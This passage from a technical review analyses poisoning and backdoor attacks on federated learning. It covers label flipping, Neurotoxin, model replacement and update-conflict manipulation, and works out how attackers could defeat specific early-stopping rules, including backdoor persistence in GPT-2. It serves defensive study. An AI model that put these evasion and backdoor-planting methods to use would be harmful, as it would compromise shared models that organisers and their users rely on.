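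| Airplane as bird (CIFAR-10) | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Coat as shirt (Fashion-MNIST) | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Trouser as dress (Fashion-MNIST) | 84.3% | 96.3% |

If five of the 50 clients are malicious and the server picks five at random, about 42% of rounds include at least one malicious client. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the result is then nearly as likely to fall in one of the two columns as in the other. Attackers can raise their chance of being picked by being available more often. When Tolpegin and colleagues made malicious clients more likely than honest ones to be chosen after round 75, source-class recall fell by more than 20 points in some settings where at least 10% of clients were malicious.

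These results suggest continuing training for a while after an attack stops, then choosing among several late rounds instead of automatically taking the last. A patience of ten rounds could end training before a delayed recovery of 50 to 100 rounds is complete. To choose well, the server needs per-class recall on clean data, because overall accuracy barely reflects these swings.

### Critical learning periods

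Other research suggests that early damage can be permanent. In *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, Yan, Wang and Li (2021) trained image classifiers with 64 clients, choosing 12 at random in each round. Every client started with only part of its data, for example 30%, and switched to all of it at a set round. If the switch came later than about round 20, final test accuracy was much lower than in normal training, however long training continued.

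Yan and colleagues saw the same effect with constant learning rates and with different batch sizes, so it does not require a shrinking learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. In the main experiments the rate fell by 3% a round, to about a tenth of its starting value by round 75. That could have explained the effect, because a model that got its missing data late would have had little chance to use it.

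These experiments involved no attacks, but Yan, Wang and colleagues apply the idea to poisoning in *DeFL* and argue that severe poisoning early in training permanently lowers the final accuracy. Their defence, also called DeFL, uses the size of the gradients to estimate how much each layer of the network is still learning. If the total across layers grows by at least 5% from one round to the next, DeFL treats the round as critical and removes every client it suspects. In other rounds, it weights each client by its record. Each client starts with a weight of 0.5, and a client that has passed eight of ten checks has a weight of 9/12, or 0.75.

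DeFL worked well in tests with four malicious clients among the 32 in each round. On CIFAR-10, the partial-knowledge version of Fang's attack had an impact of 5.4 under DeFL, compared with 36.1 under a trimmed mean. But the tests never varied the attack's timing, so they don't show that early poisoning does lasting harm.

One test by Yan and colleagues casts some doubt on how much the critical rounds matter. When they raised the 5% threshold to as much as 50%, DeFL treated fewer early rounds as critical, and accuracy hardly changed. They credit DeFL's weighting of clients by their record, which still limits suspected clients outside the critical rounds. That may be right, but it would mean that strict removal in the early rounds adds little.

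The label-flipping and critical-period results can both be true because the damage was different. In the label-flipping experiments, most clients supplied correctly labelled dog images throughout, and the model only had to relearn one class when the attack stopped. In the critical-period experiments, every client lacked most of its data, so the early model learned from far fewer images. The outcome measures also differ, and similar final recall for one class doesn't rule out a small permanent loss in overall accuracy.

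An attack that reverses updates starting in the first round might affect the model more like the missing data did, since it disrupts everything the model is learning. Starting such an attack early, stopping it and then measuring the recovery would settle the matter, but none of these studies did this.

The organiser's best response depends on whether the damage is temporary or permanent. If it is temporary, more honest rounds will repair it, and the main danger is stopping early. If it is permanent, no later round will produce a model as good as one from a clean run, and progress may really have ended when a patience rule stops training. The remedy then is to restart or return to a checkpoint from before the attack. The organiser can't tell which case applies from a flat accuracy curve alone.

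### Which round the newer studies score

Newer studies test far more attacks and defences, but they differ in which round they score. The largest comparison here, *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tests 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings. It reports test accuracy but doesn't specify whether the figure comes from the last round, the best round or an average of several.

Fang's attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 98.5% to 76.0% when client data were IID, and from 91.4% to 54.3% when they were not. Both results are averages over the defences. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and clients made several passes through their local data between rounds.

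Across the model-poisoning attacks, average accuracy on IID data was 85.9% with the median and 75.1% with plain averaging. On non-IID data the gap was smaller, 59.7% to 56.5%, and the trimmed mean (48.8%) and Krum (45.8%) did worse than plain averaging. It is impossible to tell how much of this damage the server could have avoided by keeping the model from a different round.

The choice of round could matter a great deal in these runs, because Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 100 halfway through training and by another factor of 100 after 80%. Honest updates would then shrink sharply, while an attacker who sends random noise can keep the noise at full strength. The last round could be much worse than the best one, because honest updates would be too small to repair the damage.

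*XFED* (2026) measures an attack's impact as the difference in average accuracy over the final 10% of rounds with and without the attack. The malicious clients in its attack never communicate with each other. Each computes an honest update and subtracts a vector that points in the same direction. The vector's length depends on how much the global model has changed in past rounds, which makes the resulting update look ordinary. If the vector is longer than the honest update, the resulting update points in the opposite direction to the honest one.

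With 20% of clients malicious on MNIST, the stronger version of the attack lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points under plain averaging, 15 under a trimmed mean and 12 under a median. Accuracy started at about 95% in each case.

Averaging accuracy over many late rounds removes most of the chance variation that Tolpegin and colleagues found in the last round. The average is a fair estimate of the accuracy an organiser would get by stopping at an arbitrary point near the end. It probably overstates the damage if the organiser can identify a good earlier round. Shejwalkar and colleagues' best-round measure probably understates the damage if the organiser can't. The two kinds of result therefore can't be compared without the full accuracy curves.

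In the 2019 experiment, the partial-knowledge attack reduced the median's accuracy by 22 percentage points when measured at the last round, but by only 5 at the best round. The choice of round also reverses the ranking of two defences. The trimmed mean has half the median's error at the last round (0.14 against 0.28) but a slightly higher error at the best round (0.12 against 0.11).

Last-round scores can also make an attack look harmless when it could ruin a run that stops early. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) reran the full-knowledge version of Fang's attack against a trimmed mean on MNIST, with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. The model had a high error rate for roughly the first 1,000 rounds but was accurate by the end. In the early rounds, the attack reversed its push on only about 10% of parameters from one round to the next.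 Later it reversed more than 40% each time, so its effects largely cancelled out. A patience rule that treated the early period of high error as a plateau would have stopped training and kept a badly damaged model.

An attacker can prevent that recovery. The same study proposes an attack called PoisonedFL, which picks a random direction for each parameter at the start and pushes the parameter in that direction every round. In 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, the final model was roughly as accurate as random guessing or worse, so waiting for later rounds would not have helped.

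## Experiments with backdoors that leave overall accuracy high

Unlike an attack that ruins accuracy, a backdoor may not show up on a clean test set, even if the server owns the test set and every label in it is correct.

The reason lies in what the attacker trains for. Let D be ordinary examples with correct labels, and B the chosen inputs with the attacker's labels. The attacker looks for a model w that makes

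L(w; D) + λ · L(w; B)

as small as possible, where L is the average loss and λ sets the weight of the planted behaviour. The first term is the one honest clients minimise. The attacker and the organiser therefore want the same result on the validation set, and a high score is no evidence that the model is clean.

Suppose the server tests on 10,000 images, and 10 of them are among the attacker's chosen inputs. If the backdoor turns all 10 from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. The attack success rate can go from 0 to 100% while the stopping signal moves by no more than the δ of 0.001 in the earlier examples. A larger test set of the same kind doesn't help, because the affected share stays the same. If the trigger is something the attacker adds, such as a sticker, the test set contains no affected images. Accuracy can then fall only if learning the backdoor makes the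 model worse on other inputs, which the first term of the objective discourages.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a backdoor can leave a model's answers on all ordinary examples unchanged. The attacker adds Δ to the weights of one layer. Δ multiplied by the layer's input is zero for every ordinary example, so the model's answer stays the same. For each input the attacker has chosen, Δ shifts the layer's output to the value that produces the attacker's answer. Such a Δ exists if the layer's inputs for all the examples, ordinary and chosen, are linearly independent, which requires a layer at least as wide as the number of examples. A layer that wide would be unusual for a dataset of 50,000 images, so the proof shows why backdoors are possible more than how attackers build them. The paper also proves that checking whether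 a network departs anywhere from the correct labelling is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network, though particular networks may be easy to check.

### Early demonstrations

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji et al.) simulated ten clients training on Fashion-MNIST. One malicious client tried to make the global model classify a single image of a sandal as a sneaker, an error that would lower accuracy on the 10,000 test images by only 0.01 percentage points. The client trained on that image with the wrong label, then multiplied its update by ten to cancel the effect of averaging. The global model's confidence in the wrong label rose from 0.63 in round 2 to 0.93 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4, and the model still converged to good accuracy.

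The attack worked only when the client multiplied its update. When the client instead added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the image to its data and trained normally, the attack failed completely.

A simple attack that trains only on the planted behaviour can visibly lower overall accuracy. On a second task, predicting income from census records, it lowered accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. A version that alternated between the planted goal and ordinary training kept accuracy at 84%, and the model gave the wrong answer with a confidence of about 0.7. On Fashion-MNIST with ten target images, the simple attack also hurt accuracy, while the alternating one let the model converge.

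Wang and colleagues looked for inputs that are easy to classify but rare in the data, which they call edge cases. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so accuracy on its test set doesn't measure the backdoor, and they measured attack success on 196 separate images. The simulation had 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and began with a model that was already 77.68% accurate. Other tasks used 7s from old Swedish church records, labelled as 1s, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative.

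Honest clients had no such examples, so nothing in their training corrected the planted answer, and even plain data poisoning worked against an undefended server. When honest clients held half of the edge-case images with correct labels, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. Less frequent attacks delayed the backdoor, but it still succeeded if training ran long enough. Krum blocked the data-poisoning version, but it also rejected every honest client with correctly labelled Southwest planes.

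Wang and colleagues show accuracy and attack success as curves. The *SoK* benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives figures for edge-case attacks and several others, averaged over defences, training algorithms, and IID and non-IID data:

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | – | 71.2% | – |
| Fixed trigger (BadNets) | 94.2% | 73.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
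| Trigger split among clients (DBA) | 93.3% | 39.6% | 69.3% | 63.3% |
| Edge-case | 84.5% | 59.7% | 66.2% | 40.5% |
| Model replacement | 69.9% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 57.3% |

The fixed trigger worked on about three quarters of the chosen inputs and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges its update enough to overwrite the global model, lowered accuracy by 25 points on MNIST. So a backdoor doesn't always leave accuracy high, and a badly tuned one can be conspicuous. The averages also include defences that performed badly. Bucketing, for example, averaged only 48% accuracy on MNIST under data-poisoning attacks.

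### Fifty rounds of poisoned fine-tuning

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) followed two attacks round by round in a setting closer to current practice, where federated learning adapts a model that already works. They first fine-tuned MobileNetV4-Conv-Small, a compact image classifier pretrained on photographs, centrally on ten kinds of sketch from Quick, Draw!, a public collection of doodles, and it reached 97.5% test accuracy. Ten clients with non-IID data then trained it for 50 rounds with FedAvg. All ten clients took part in every round and updated only the final layer, which has 12,810 of the model's 970,762 parameters.

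The server measured accuracy on 5,000 clean sketches. About 80% of these were also in the central training set, so the absolute scores are inflated, but comparisons between runs are still valid.

In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. In the backdoor attack, they added a white 32-pixel mark to the corner of 20% of their sketches and labelled those as donuts. Attack success is the share of clean circles (for label flipping) or marked sketches of other classes (for the backdoor) that the model classifies as donuts. The table gives the results after round 50.

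| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Flipping: accuracy | Flipping: attack success | Backdoor: accuracy | Backdoor: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97.62% | 0.60% | 97.64% | 0.42% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 97.64% | 0.60% | 97.64% | 0.73% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 96.48% | 12.60% | 97.34% | 21.87% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 97.68% | 0.60% | 97.10% | 31.27% |
| 10 | 100% | 87.92% | 97.80% | 96.84% | 54.71% |

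Three malicious clients did more damage by label flipping than five did. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew the malicious clients separately for each run, and the three happened to hold 64.3% of all circles, while the five held only 21.4%. As with the relabelled 7s earlier, the damage depends on whether most examples of the class carry the wrong label. The malicious share α was 0.34 with three clients and 0.50 with five, so ranking the two attacks by α would have put them in the wrong order.

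When all ten clients flipped labels, overall accuracy fell by 9.7 points, about the drop expected from losing one class in ten. A successful backdoor doesn't directly lower overall accuracy, because no test sketch contains the mark. With five malicious clients, the backdoor succeeded on nearly a third of marked sketches, while overall accuracy fell by 0.54 points.

Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that clean accuracy alone would not reveal the backdoor. That is probably right in practice, although accuracy did fall slightly. In their clean baseline run, it stayed between 97.60% and 97.74% in every round, and 97.10% is below that range. A server operator with a clean run for comparison might notice 27 extra errors among 5,000 sketches, but would have little reason to blame a backdoor, since the clients' sketches were unusually difficult and could have shifted the model by themselves. Each setting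 also ran only once, so the normal variation between runs is unknown.

### Whether stopping earlier would have helped

Accuracy in these runs was flat from the start because the model was already trained, but the backdoor attack's success rate was still rising when training ended. With five malicious clients, it rose from 27.3% at round 40 to 31.3% at round 50. With ten, it passed 50% at round 38.

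Stopping earlier would have helped here. A patience rule with a δ of 0.1 points and a patience of 10, applied to the server's own accuracy, would have stopped the clean run at round 10, because accuracy began at 97.66% and never exceeded 97.74%. It would probably have stopped the backdoor runs at the same point, since the attack didn't raise accuracy. Attack success was then still below 50%, even with every client malicious. The organiser would have lost little by stopping then, because the clients' training accuracy rose by only 1.15 points over 50 clean rounds, more than half of it in the first four.

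The rule would have limited the backdoor without detecting it, because it would have ended training once the model had little left to learn. Stopping on other signals from the same clean run would have allowed more poisoned rounds. The clients' validation loss was lowest at round 10 and their training loss at round 17. With the same patience and no δ, training would have ended at about round 20 using validation loss and round 27 using training loss.

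Even ten rounds of training can be too many. When all ten clients flipped labels, attack success passed 80% at round 7, so a server that stopped at round 10 and kept the latest model would have kept a compromised one. If it had kept the most accurate model instead, it would probably have gone back to a very early round, possibly the starting model.

In Bhagoji's experiment, by contrast, the attack succeeded while accuracy was still climbing. Training ended when test accuracy reached 91% or after 40 rounds. Two variants of the attack ran for 14 and 15 rounds, but the model was already almost certain of the wrong answer by round 4. Stopping before round 4 would have avoided the backdoor, but the model would not yet have been accurate.

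An attacker can also wait for the plateau, when model replacement is easiest. Suppose the current global model is w, the attacker wants w′, and its client has weight nₖ/n in the average. It sends an update of (n/nₖ) · (w′ − w). Near convergence, honest updates are close to zero, so the new global model is approximately

w + (nₖ/n) · (n/nₖ) · (w′ − w) = w′

A patience rule continues training for several rounds after progress stops, which gives this attacker more chances to take part at the right time. Limiting the size of updates would make it harder to replace the model in a single round.

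In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) simulated training with 500 clients, 175 of them malicious. The server picked five clients at random each round and took the median of their updates. The attacker waited until the model was nearly trained and at least three of the five clients were malicious, enough to control the median. Malicious clients form such a majority in nearly a quarter of rounds. The backdoored model scored higher on clean images than an honestly trained one, with 98.81% against 98.78% on MNIST and 74.70% against 72.71% on CIFAR-10.

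### How long backdoors last after attackers leave

If attackers drop out, further honest training can erase a backdoor. Honest updates keep changing the parameters that ordinary examples depend on and eventually overwrite the attacker's changes. In Bhagoji's tests, where ten of 100 clients took part in each round, the planted error disappeared in some of the rounds without the malicious client, although it was present at the end of training.

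Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, designed an attack to survive this process. The attacker finds the few per cent of parameters that changed most in the last global update and plants the backdoor only in the others, which honest clients are less likely to change much.

The experiments used ten clients per round, one of them malicious while the attack lasted, and the server capped the size of every update. A backdoor's lifespan was the number of rounds after the last attack before its success rate fell below 50%. The table compares the lifespans of an ordinary backdoor and Neurotoxin, and gives the model's accuracy on normal inputs during the Neurotoxin runs.

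| Task | Lifespan, ordinary backdoor | Lifespan, Neurotoxin | Accuracy when attack began | Accuracy when attack ended | Accuracy when backdoor had faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction (Reddit) | 11 rounds | 67 rounds | 16.65% | 16.42% | 16.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 116 rounds | 279 rounds | 67.5% | 62.34% | 78.06% |
| CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes) | 943 rounds | 1,723 rounds | 39.94% | 49.86% | 54.05% |

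On the Reddit dataset, accuracy was almost the same before the attack, with the backdoor in place, and after the backdoor had faded, so it could not show which model was safe to keep. Even the ordinary backdoor lasted longer than an early-stopping patience of ten rounds after only 40 rounds of attack, and it lasted 55 rounds after 100 rounds of attack.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about five points between the start and end of the attack, then rose well above its starting level as honest training continued. A server that kept training and chose the most accurate of the models from these three points would have picked the last one, in which the backdoor had faded. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose both during and after the attack, so a server that stopped soon after the attack could have kept a backdoored model whose accuracy was the highest so far.

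Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted even longer on a handwritten-digit task with edge-case inputs, where its success rate stayed above 50% for thousands of rounds. Ordinary backdoors were also much harder to erase from GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters, than from the smaller model in the Reddit row. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large models may generally be harder to clean in this way.

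These backdoors last much longer than the effects of early label flipping, after which source-class recall recovers quickly. The organiser can't use their lifespans to set a fixed number of extra rounds, because a lifespan is counted from when the last attacker leaves, and the organiser doesn't know when that is. In *Federated Art Chase* the attackers never left, so every extra round strengthened the backdoor.

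### Attack success is invisible to the defender

The researchers could plot attack success because they had chosen the trigger. Without knowing the trigger, a server operator would have no reason to add a white mark to the corner of the test sketches or to collect pictures of Southwest planes. Attack success therefore cannot serve as a stopping signal, and the benefit of stopping at round 10 is visible only in hindsight.

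Testing a model with guessed triggers offers limited protection. If the server tried a different mark in a different corner from the attacker's, a backdoored model might well behave like a clean one, which classified 0.42% of marked sketches as donuts. A low rate for one trigger doesn't rule out a backdoor that uses another. Defences that rely on trusted data or clients' votes also have to work without knowledge of the trigger, so they must look for indirect signs of an attack.

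These experiments also did not compare stopping rules. Bhagoji and colleagues ended training at a target accuracy, while the other studies mostly followed set schedules. Their accuracy figures therefore give only indirect evidence of how a patience rule would have behaved, and an attacker who knew the rule could have timed the backdoor to suit it.

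## Stopping rules tested only without attackers

Malicious clients can easily distort averaged scores, so an organiser might prefer a stopping rule that doesn't use them. Researchers have proposed several, mostly to save computation, and report good results, but they tested them only with honest clients. One rule scores the model on artificial images, another tracks how far the model has moved, and a third counts disagreements between clients' updates. Two methods for handling accidental labelling errors also borrow from early stopping. No later study seems to have tested any of these under poisoning, so the attacks described below are predictions based on the published definitions.

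### Scoring the model on generated images

A server that has no test data can generate some. In *When to Stop Federated Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used image generators such as Stable Diffusion to produce chest X-rays before training began. The server prompts the generator with each of 14 diagnoses, collects 10 to 100 images per diagnosis, and labels each image with the diagnosis in its prompt. After each round, the server measures the global model's accuracy on this fixed set and applies a patience rule that compares each score with the previous round's instead of the best so far. When training stops, the server keeps the latest model.

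The test used 100 clients with non-IID sets of real X-rays. With FedAvg, training stopped at round 47, while the most accurate model on real test images came at round 91. Stopping early lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, to 80.95%. That result comes from the best combination of generator, number of images and patience, which an organiser would not know in advance. In a broader comparison on the same data split, FedAvg stopped at round 48 and lost 0.72 points of accuracy. Across six training methods and four degrees of non-IID data, accuracy fell by less than one point in 22 of 24 cases and by about two points in the other two. With 20 or fewer images per diagnosis, or a patience of 1, training stopped 20 to 75 rounds away from the best round.

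Malicious clients can't alter these images or their labels, and they can't report false scores because the server computes the score itself. However, they still influence the model it scores.

An attacker can exploit a rule that compares each score only with the previous one. Suppose accuracy has levelled off at 80%, and an attacker pushes it down to 79% every other round. The score then rises every second round, so the counter never passes 1 and training continues to its limit without improving on 80%. An ordinary patience rule would have stopped training. Chance fluctuations could also keep training going. If scores on a plateau varied independently and never tied, the probability of no rise in a given stretch of ten rounds would be about 1 in 40 million. Where training did stop with a patience of 10, the scores must have tied or drifted downwards for long stretches.

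Keeping the latest model is also risky. The rule stops training when the score has failed to rise for several rounds in a row, so the latest model has the lowest score of those rounds, or ties for it. If an attack is slowly ruining the model, the server detects the decline, waits out the patience period, and then keeps the most damaged version. Saving the best-scoring model instead would fix this with almost no overhead, but it would not help against an attack like Fang's, which makes the model level off too early.

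A backdoor stays invisible on generated images, as it does on clean real ones, because nothing leads the generator to include the attacker's trigger. Generated images may also add a weakness. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion and produce similar X-rays. If these differ consistently from real ones, an attacker could try to train the model to diagnose the generated images correctly and the real ones badly. Honest clients train on real X-rays, which would counteract the attack, so it might well fail. Lee and colleagues leave the quality of the generated images to future work.

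### Measuring how far the model has moved

Much the same team then did away with validation data altogether. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Rounds*, the paper on data-free stopping mentioned earlier, had the server watch only the global model's parameters. Let δ_r be the distance between the model after round r and the model at the start, that is, the square root of the sum of all squared parameter changes. (With a round number attached, δ means this distance and not the minimum improvement.) The growth rate is

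g_r = |δ_r − δ_(r−1)| / δ_(r−1)

If g_r is below 0.01, a counter goes up by one; otherwise it returns to zero. When the counter reaches ten, training stops and the server keeps the latest model. A distance that goes from 40 to 40.2 has a growth rate of 0.005 and raises the counter, while a move from 40 to 41 gives 0.025 and resets it. Dividing by the distance lets the same threshold work for training methods that take larger or smaller steps.

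The experiments used 100 clients, ten in each round, and three kinds of medical image. With FedAvg on skin lesions, a rule based on validation loss stopped at round 29 with 44.86% accuracy, and one based on validation accuracy stopped at round 39 with 47.17%. The growth rule continued to round 79 and reached 58.34%. On colon pathology, the validation rules stopped at round 50 with 84.53% and round 74 with 88.58%, and the growth rule stopped at round 93 with 90.45%.

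The growth rule did better because it trained for longer. Even round 79 was too early to stop for skin lesions, since FedAvg reached 66.12% in the same setting when Lee and colleagues compared training methods. A validation rule with more patience might have done as well. The growth rule's advantage also varied widely with the data and the training method, from 37 points above the best validation rule to 13 points below it.

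The growth rate shrinks even if the model never slows down, because the distance in the denominator keeps growing. If the model moves by the same amount in the same direction every round, then g_r = 1/(r − 1), which first falls below 0.01 in round 102, and the rule stops training in round 111. If each step is the same size but at right angles to the total displacement so far, as random steps nearly are in a large network, δ_r grows with the square root of r and training stops in round 60. The reported stops at rounds 79 and 93 lie between these two, so they are weak evidence that the model had finished learning. A fixed limit of 80 or 90 rounds might have worked as well.

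Lee and colleagues also ran the rule on models that had learned nothing. With too high a learning rate, accuracy on skin lesions stayed at 14.3%, which is chance for seven classes. With the threshold raised to 0.1, the rule stopped FedAvg at round 15 of a possible 500, exactly the round that the right-angle calculation gives for this threshold. The team presents quick stopping as an advantage because it avoids running bad configurations to the end. The result also shows that the rule detects whether a model has settled, not whether it is correct. The rule would probably also have stopped under the attack by Fang and colleagues and kept the poisoned model, since that model converged too.

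Clients report nothing under this rule, but they can move the model. Suppose the model has settled at a distance of 50. A change of 0.5 gives a growth rate of 0.5 / 50 = 0.01, which is not below the threshold, so the counter resets to zero. One such push every ten rounds keeps the counter from passing nine, and training continues to the maximum number of rounds. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so the attacker can push outwards once and slightly further inwards ten rounds later, which leaves the model about where it was, with little loss of accuracy.

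An attacker acting alone in a plain average of ten equal clients must add a change of length 5 to its update to do this, so a tighter cap on update size would block it. The attacker also has to take part at the right time. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, a single attacker has about a 35% chance of not being picked in any given run of ten rounds. With ten attackers, the chance that none is picked in such a run is about 1 in 64,000.

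The opposite problem is a large move that barely changes the distance. If an update moves the model by 5 at right angles to the line from its starting point, the distance goes from 50 to √(50² + 5²), or about 50.25. The growth rate is 0.005, so the round counts as quiet, even though the model moved ten times as far as in the push that resets the counter. An attacker could plant a backdoor this way near the end of training, which would then stop on schedule with the backdoor in the final model. A server could detect such moves by also checking the length of each round's total update, which doesn't depend on the update's direction.

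### Stopping when updates conflict

*FLrce* (Niu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) stops training when clients' updates conflict. Early on, most updates point in roughly the same direction. Once the model is good, each client's data pull it towards a slightly different optimum, and the model can move back and forth between these optima without improving for everyone.

The server counts two clients' updates as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. For each client in the round, it counts how many other clients' updates conflict with that client's, then averages these counts. Training stops as soon as the average reaches a threshold. If one of four updates conflicts with the other three, which don't conflict with each other, the counts are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the average is 1.5.

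The server checks for conflict only in rounds where it chooses the clients whose past updates agreed most with the other clients' updates. In other rounds, it chooses clients at random. At first it always chooses at random, but by round 44 the chance that it chooses by past agreement is about 58%.

The experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data, with ten taking part in each round, and ran for at most 100 rounds. They covered handwritten characters (EMNIST), spoken words (Google Speech) and CIFAR images. The table gives the round in which training stopped and the accuracy at that point.

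| Dataset | Threshold 5 | Threshold 5.5 | Threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | round 44, 80.6% | round 83, 82.2% | did not stop |
| Google Speech | round 36, 60.5% | round 52, 66.0% | did not stop |
| CIFAR-10 | round 63, 57.8% | round 81, 56.5% | round 85, 56.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | round 47, 37.1% | round 48, 37.0% | round 69, 36.9% |

Niu and colleagues set the conflict threshold at 5.5 for Google Speech and 5 for the other datasets, so training ended between rounds 44 and 63. Compared with running the same method for all 100 rounds, stopping early lowered accuracy by about 2% on EMNIST and 4% on Google Speech, and slightly improved the results on CIFAR. The method is sensitive to the threshold. Raising it by 0.5 nearly doubled the length of training on EMNIST, and thresholds below 5 ended runs too early, with low accuracy.

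This sensitivity matters because malicious clients can create or suppress conflict. Niu and colleagues mention malicious updates as one reason for their design, but they tested it only with honest clients. The next table shows how far malicious clients could shift the average count if they knew the honest updates. They raise it by sending updates that conflict with everyone's, including each other's, and lower it by sending updates that conflict with no one's.

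| Malicious clients among ten | Highest count if honest updates all agree | Lowest count if honest updates all conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 5, four malicious clients can stop training even when the honest clients agree completely, and three can keep it running whatever the honest clients send. When the honest clients partly disagree, one malicious client can be enough to do either. If 45% of the pairs of honest clients conflict, the count is 4.05 without an attacker, but replacing one honest update with one that conflicts with all the others raises it to 5.04, which stops training. If 60% conflict, the count is 5.4 and training should stop, but replacing one honest update with one that conflicts with no others lowers it to 4.32, so training continues.

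Cosine similarity does not depend on an update's length, so a tiny update counts as much as a large one. Capping the size of updates, or replacing the average with a median, would give the model some protection but would not change the conflict count.

The server's client selection offers some protection. A client that conflicts with the others in every round gets a low agreement score, and the server stops choosing it for the rounds in which it checks for conflict. An attacker would have to send updates that agree with the others until the server chose it for one of those rounds, and then send a hostile update. Because the rule has no patience period, a single round above the threshold ends training. The server also merges the updates before it checks them, so the model it keeps includes the hostile update that triggered the stop.

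Prolonging training is easier for the attacker, because sending updates that agree with the honest ones reduces conflict and also gets the attacker selected more often. Those updates could also carry a backdoor, since an update can point in broadly the same direction as the honest ones and still contain the attacker's changes.

### Accidental label errors and late memorisation

Early stopping has long been a remedy for accidental label errors, such as annotators' mistakes. It depends on the order in which networks learn. In the experiments in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), a network first predicted the true class even for many examples with wrong labels, and only later memorised the wrong labels. Correctly labelled images of cats, for example, have features in common, so they push the model in a similar direction. Random errors push it in many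 directions and largely cancel out, so the model can fit them only one at a time.

This explains why a score that mixes correct and wrong labels can still be useful. Let ε be the share of wrong labels, C the model's accuracy on correctly labelled examples, and W the share of wrong labels that it reproduces. The pooled accuracy is (1 − ε) · C + ε · W, the same formula as for honest and malicious scores. When the errors are random, however, W stays close to zero while the model learns real patterns. If ε is 0.2 and C rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the pooled score rises from about 0.40 to 0.72. The pooled score understates C throughout, but it rises and levels off when C does. In the digit example, by contrast, malicious clients' scores rose while honest clients' accuracy fell.

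*FedEFC* (Yu, Ahn and Kang, 2025) uses such a pooled score to decide when to change the training method. Each client measures the global model's accuracy on its own training data, including any wrong labels, and the server takes the unweighted mean. After three rounds without a new best mean on MNIST, or six on CIFAR, training switches to a corrected loss. Each client compares its labels with the global model's confident predictions to estimate how often each true class carries each wrong label, then adjusts its loss accordingly.

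On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, FedEFC reached 85.85% accuracy, compared with 58.42% for FedAvg and 88.93% for FedAvg on clean labels. Most of the improvement seems to come from FedEFC's correction method rather than its timing, since two older correction methods started at a point chosen the same way reached only 60.61% and 66.20%.

*FedES* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies early stopping to parts of each client's model instead of to the whole run. After ten ordinary rounds, the server uses each client's update to estimate how clean that client's labels are. It multiplies each parameter by the change the client made to it, on the theory that clean data produce more large products. It then compares the spread of these products with that of the global model and gives the client a quality score from 0 (the worst in the federation) to 1 (the best). A client with a low score updates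 fewer of its parameters, takes smaller steps and has less weight in the average.

With 20 clients, IID data and an average of half the labels wrong, FedES reached 85.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the errors were random, compared with 55.59% for FedAvg. When the labels were more often changed to particular wrong classes, the improvement was only from 50.28% to 60.34%. These figures are the best test accuracies in each run, so the organiser would need to know which round to keep to achieve them.

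Late memorisation may also be less consistent in federated learning. *FNBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for noisy labels, reproduced the usual rise and fall in test accuracy when all clients had IID data and the same label error rate. When error rates differed between clients, the pattern did not appear consistently, whether the data were IID or non-IID. A stopping rule that relies on detecting the turning point may therefore not find one.

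Even in centralised training, early stopping doesn't always help when networks memorise bad labels late in training. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled pictures and 1,400 pictures of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small or shallow networks got worse at recognising new cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper ones did best after they had memorised every car, so stopping early gained nothing. The result was similar when the random labels were on pictures of cats and dogs. In one example from a simpler model that they solved exactly, early stopping helped only when more than about 26% of labels were random, and then by tenths of a percentage point.

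### Why deliberate labels may behave differently

An attacker's wrong labels are usually consistent, so the model can learn them as a pattern. Suppose 81% of the 7s in a federation are mislabeled, as in the earlier digit example. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, each wrong label appears on 9% of the 7s, and the correct label is still the most common at 19%. If every wrong label is a 1, the model learns to classify 7s as 1s, and the correct labels look like errors. With ten classes, the correct label remains the most common until 90% of labels are wrong if the errors are random, but only until 50% are wrong if they all agree.

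FedES's weaker results on class-specific errors fit this account. FedEFC did well on errors that were also concentrated, with about four fifths of the possible wrong labels never occurring. But those errors followed the same pattern across the federation, and every client reported its accuracy truthfully.

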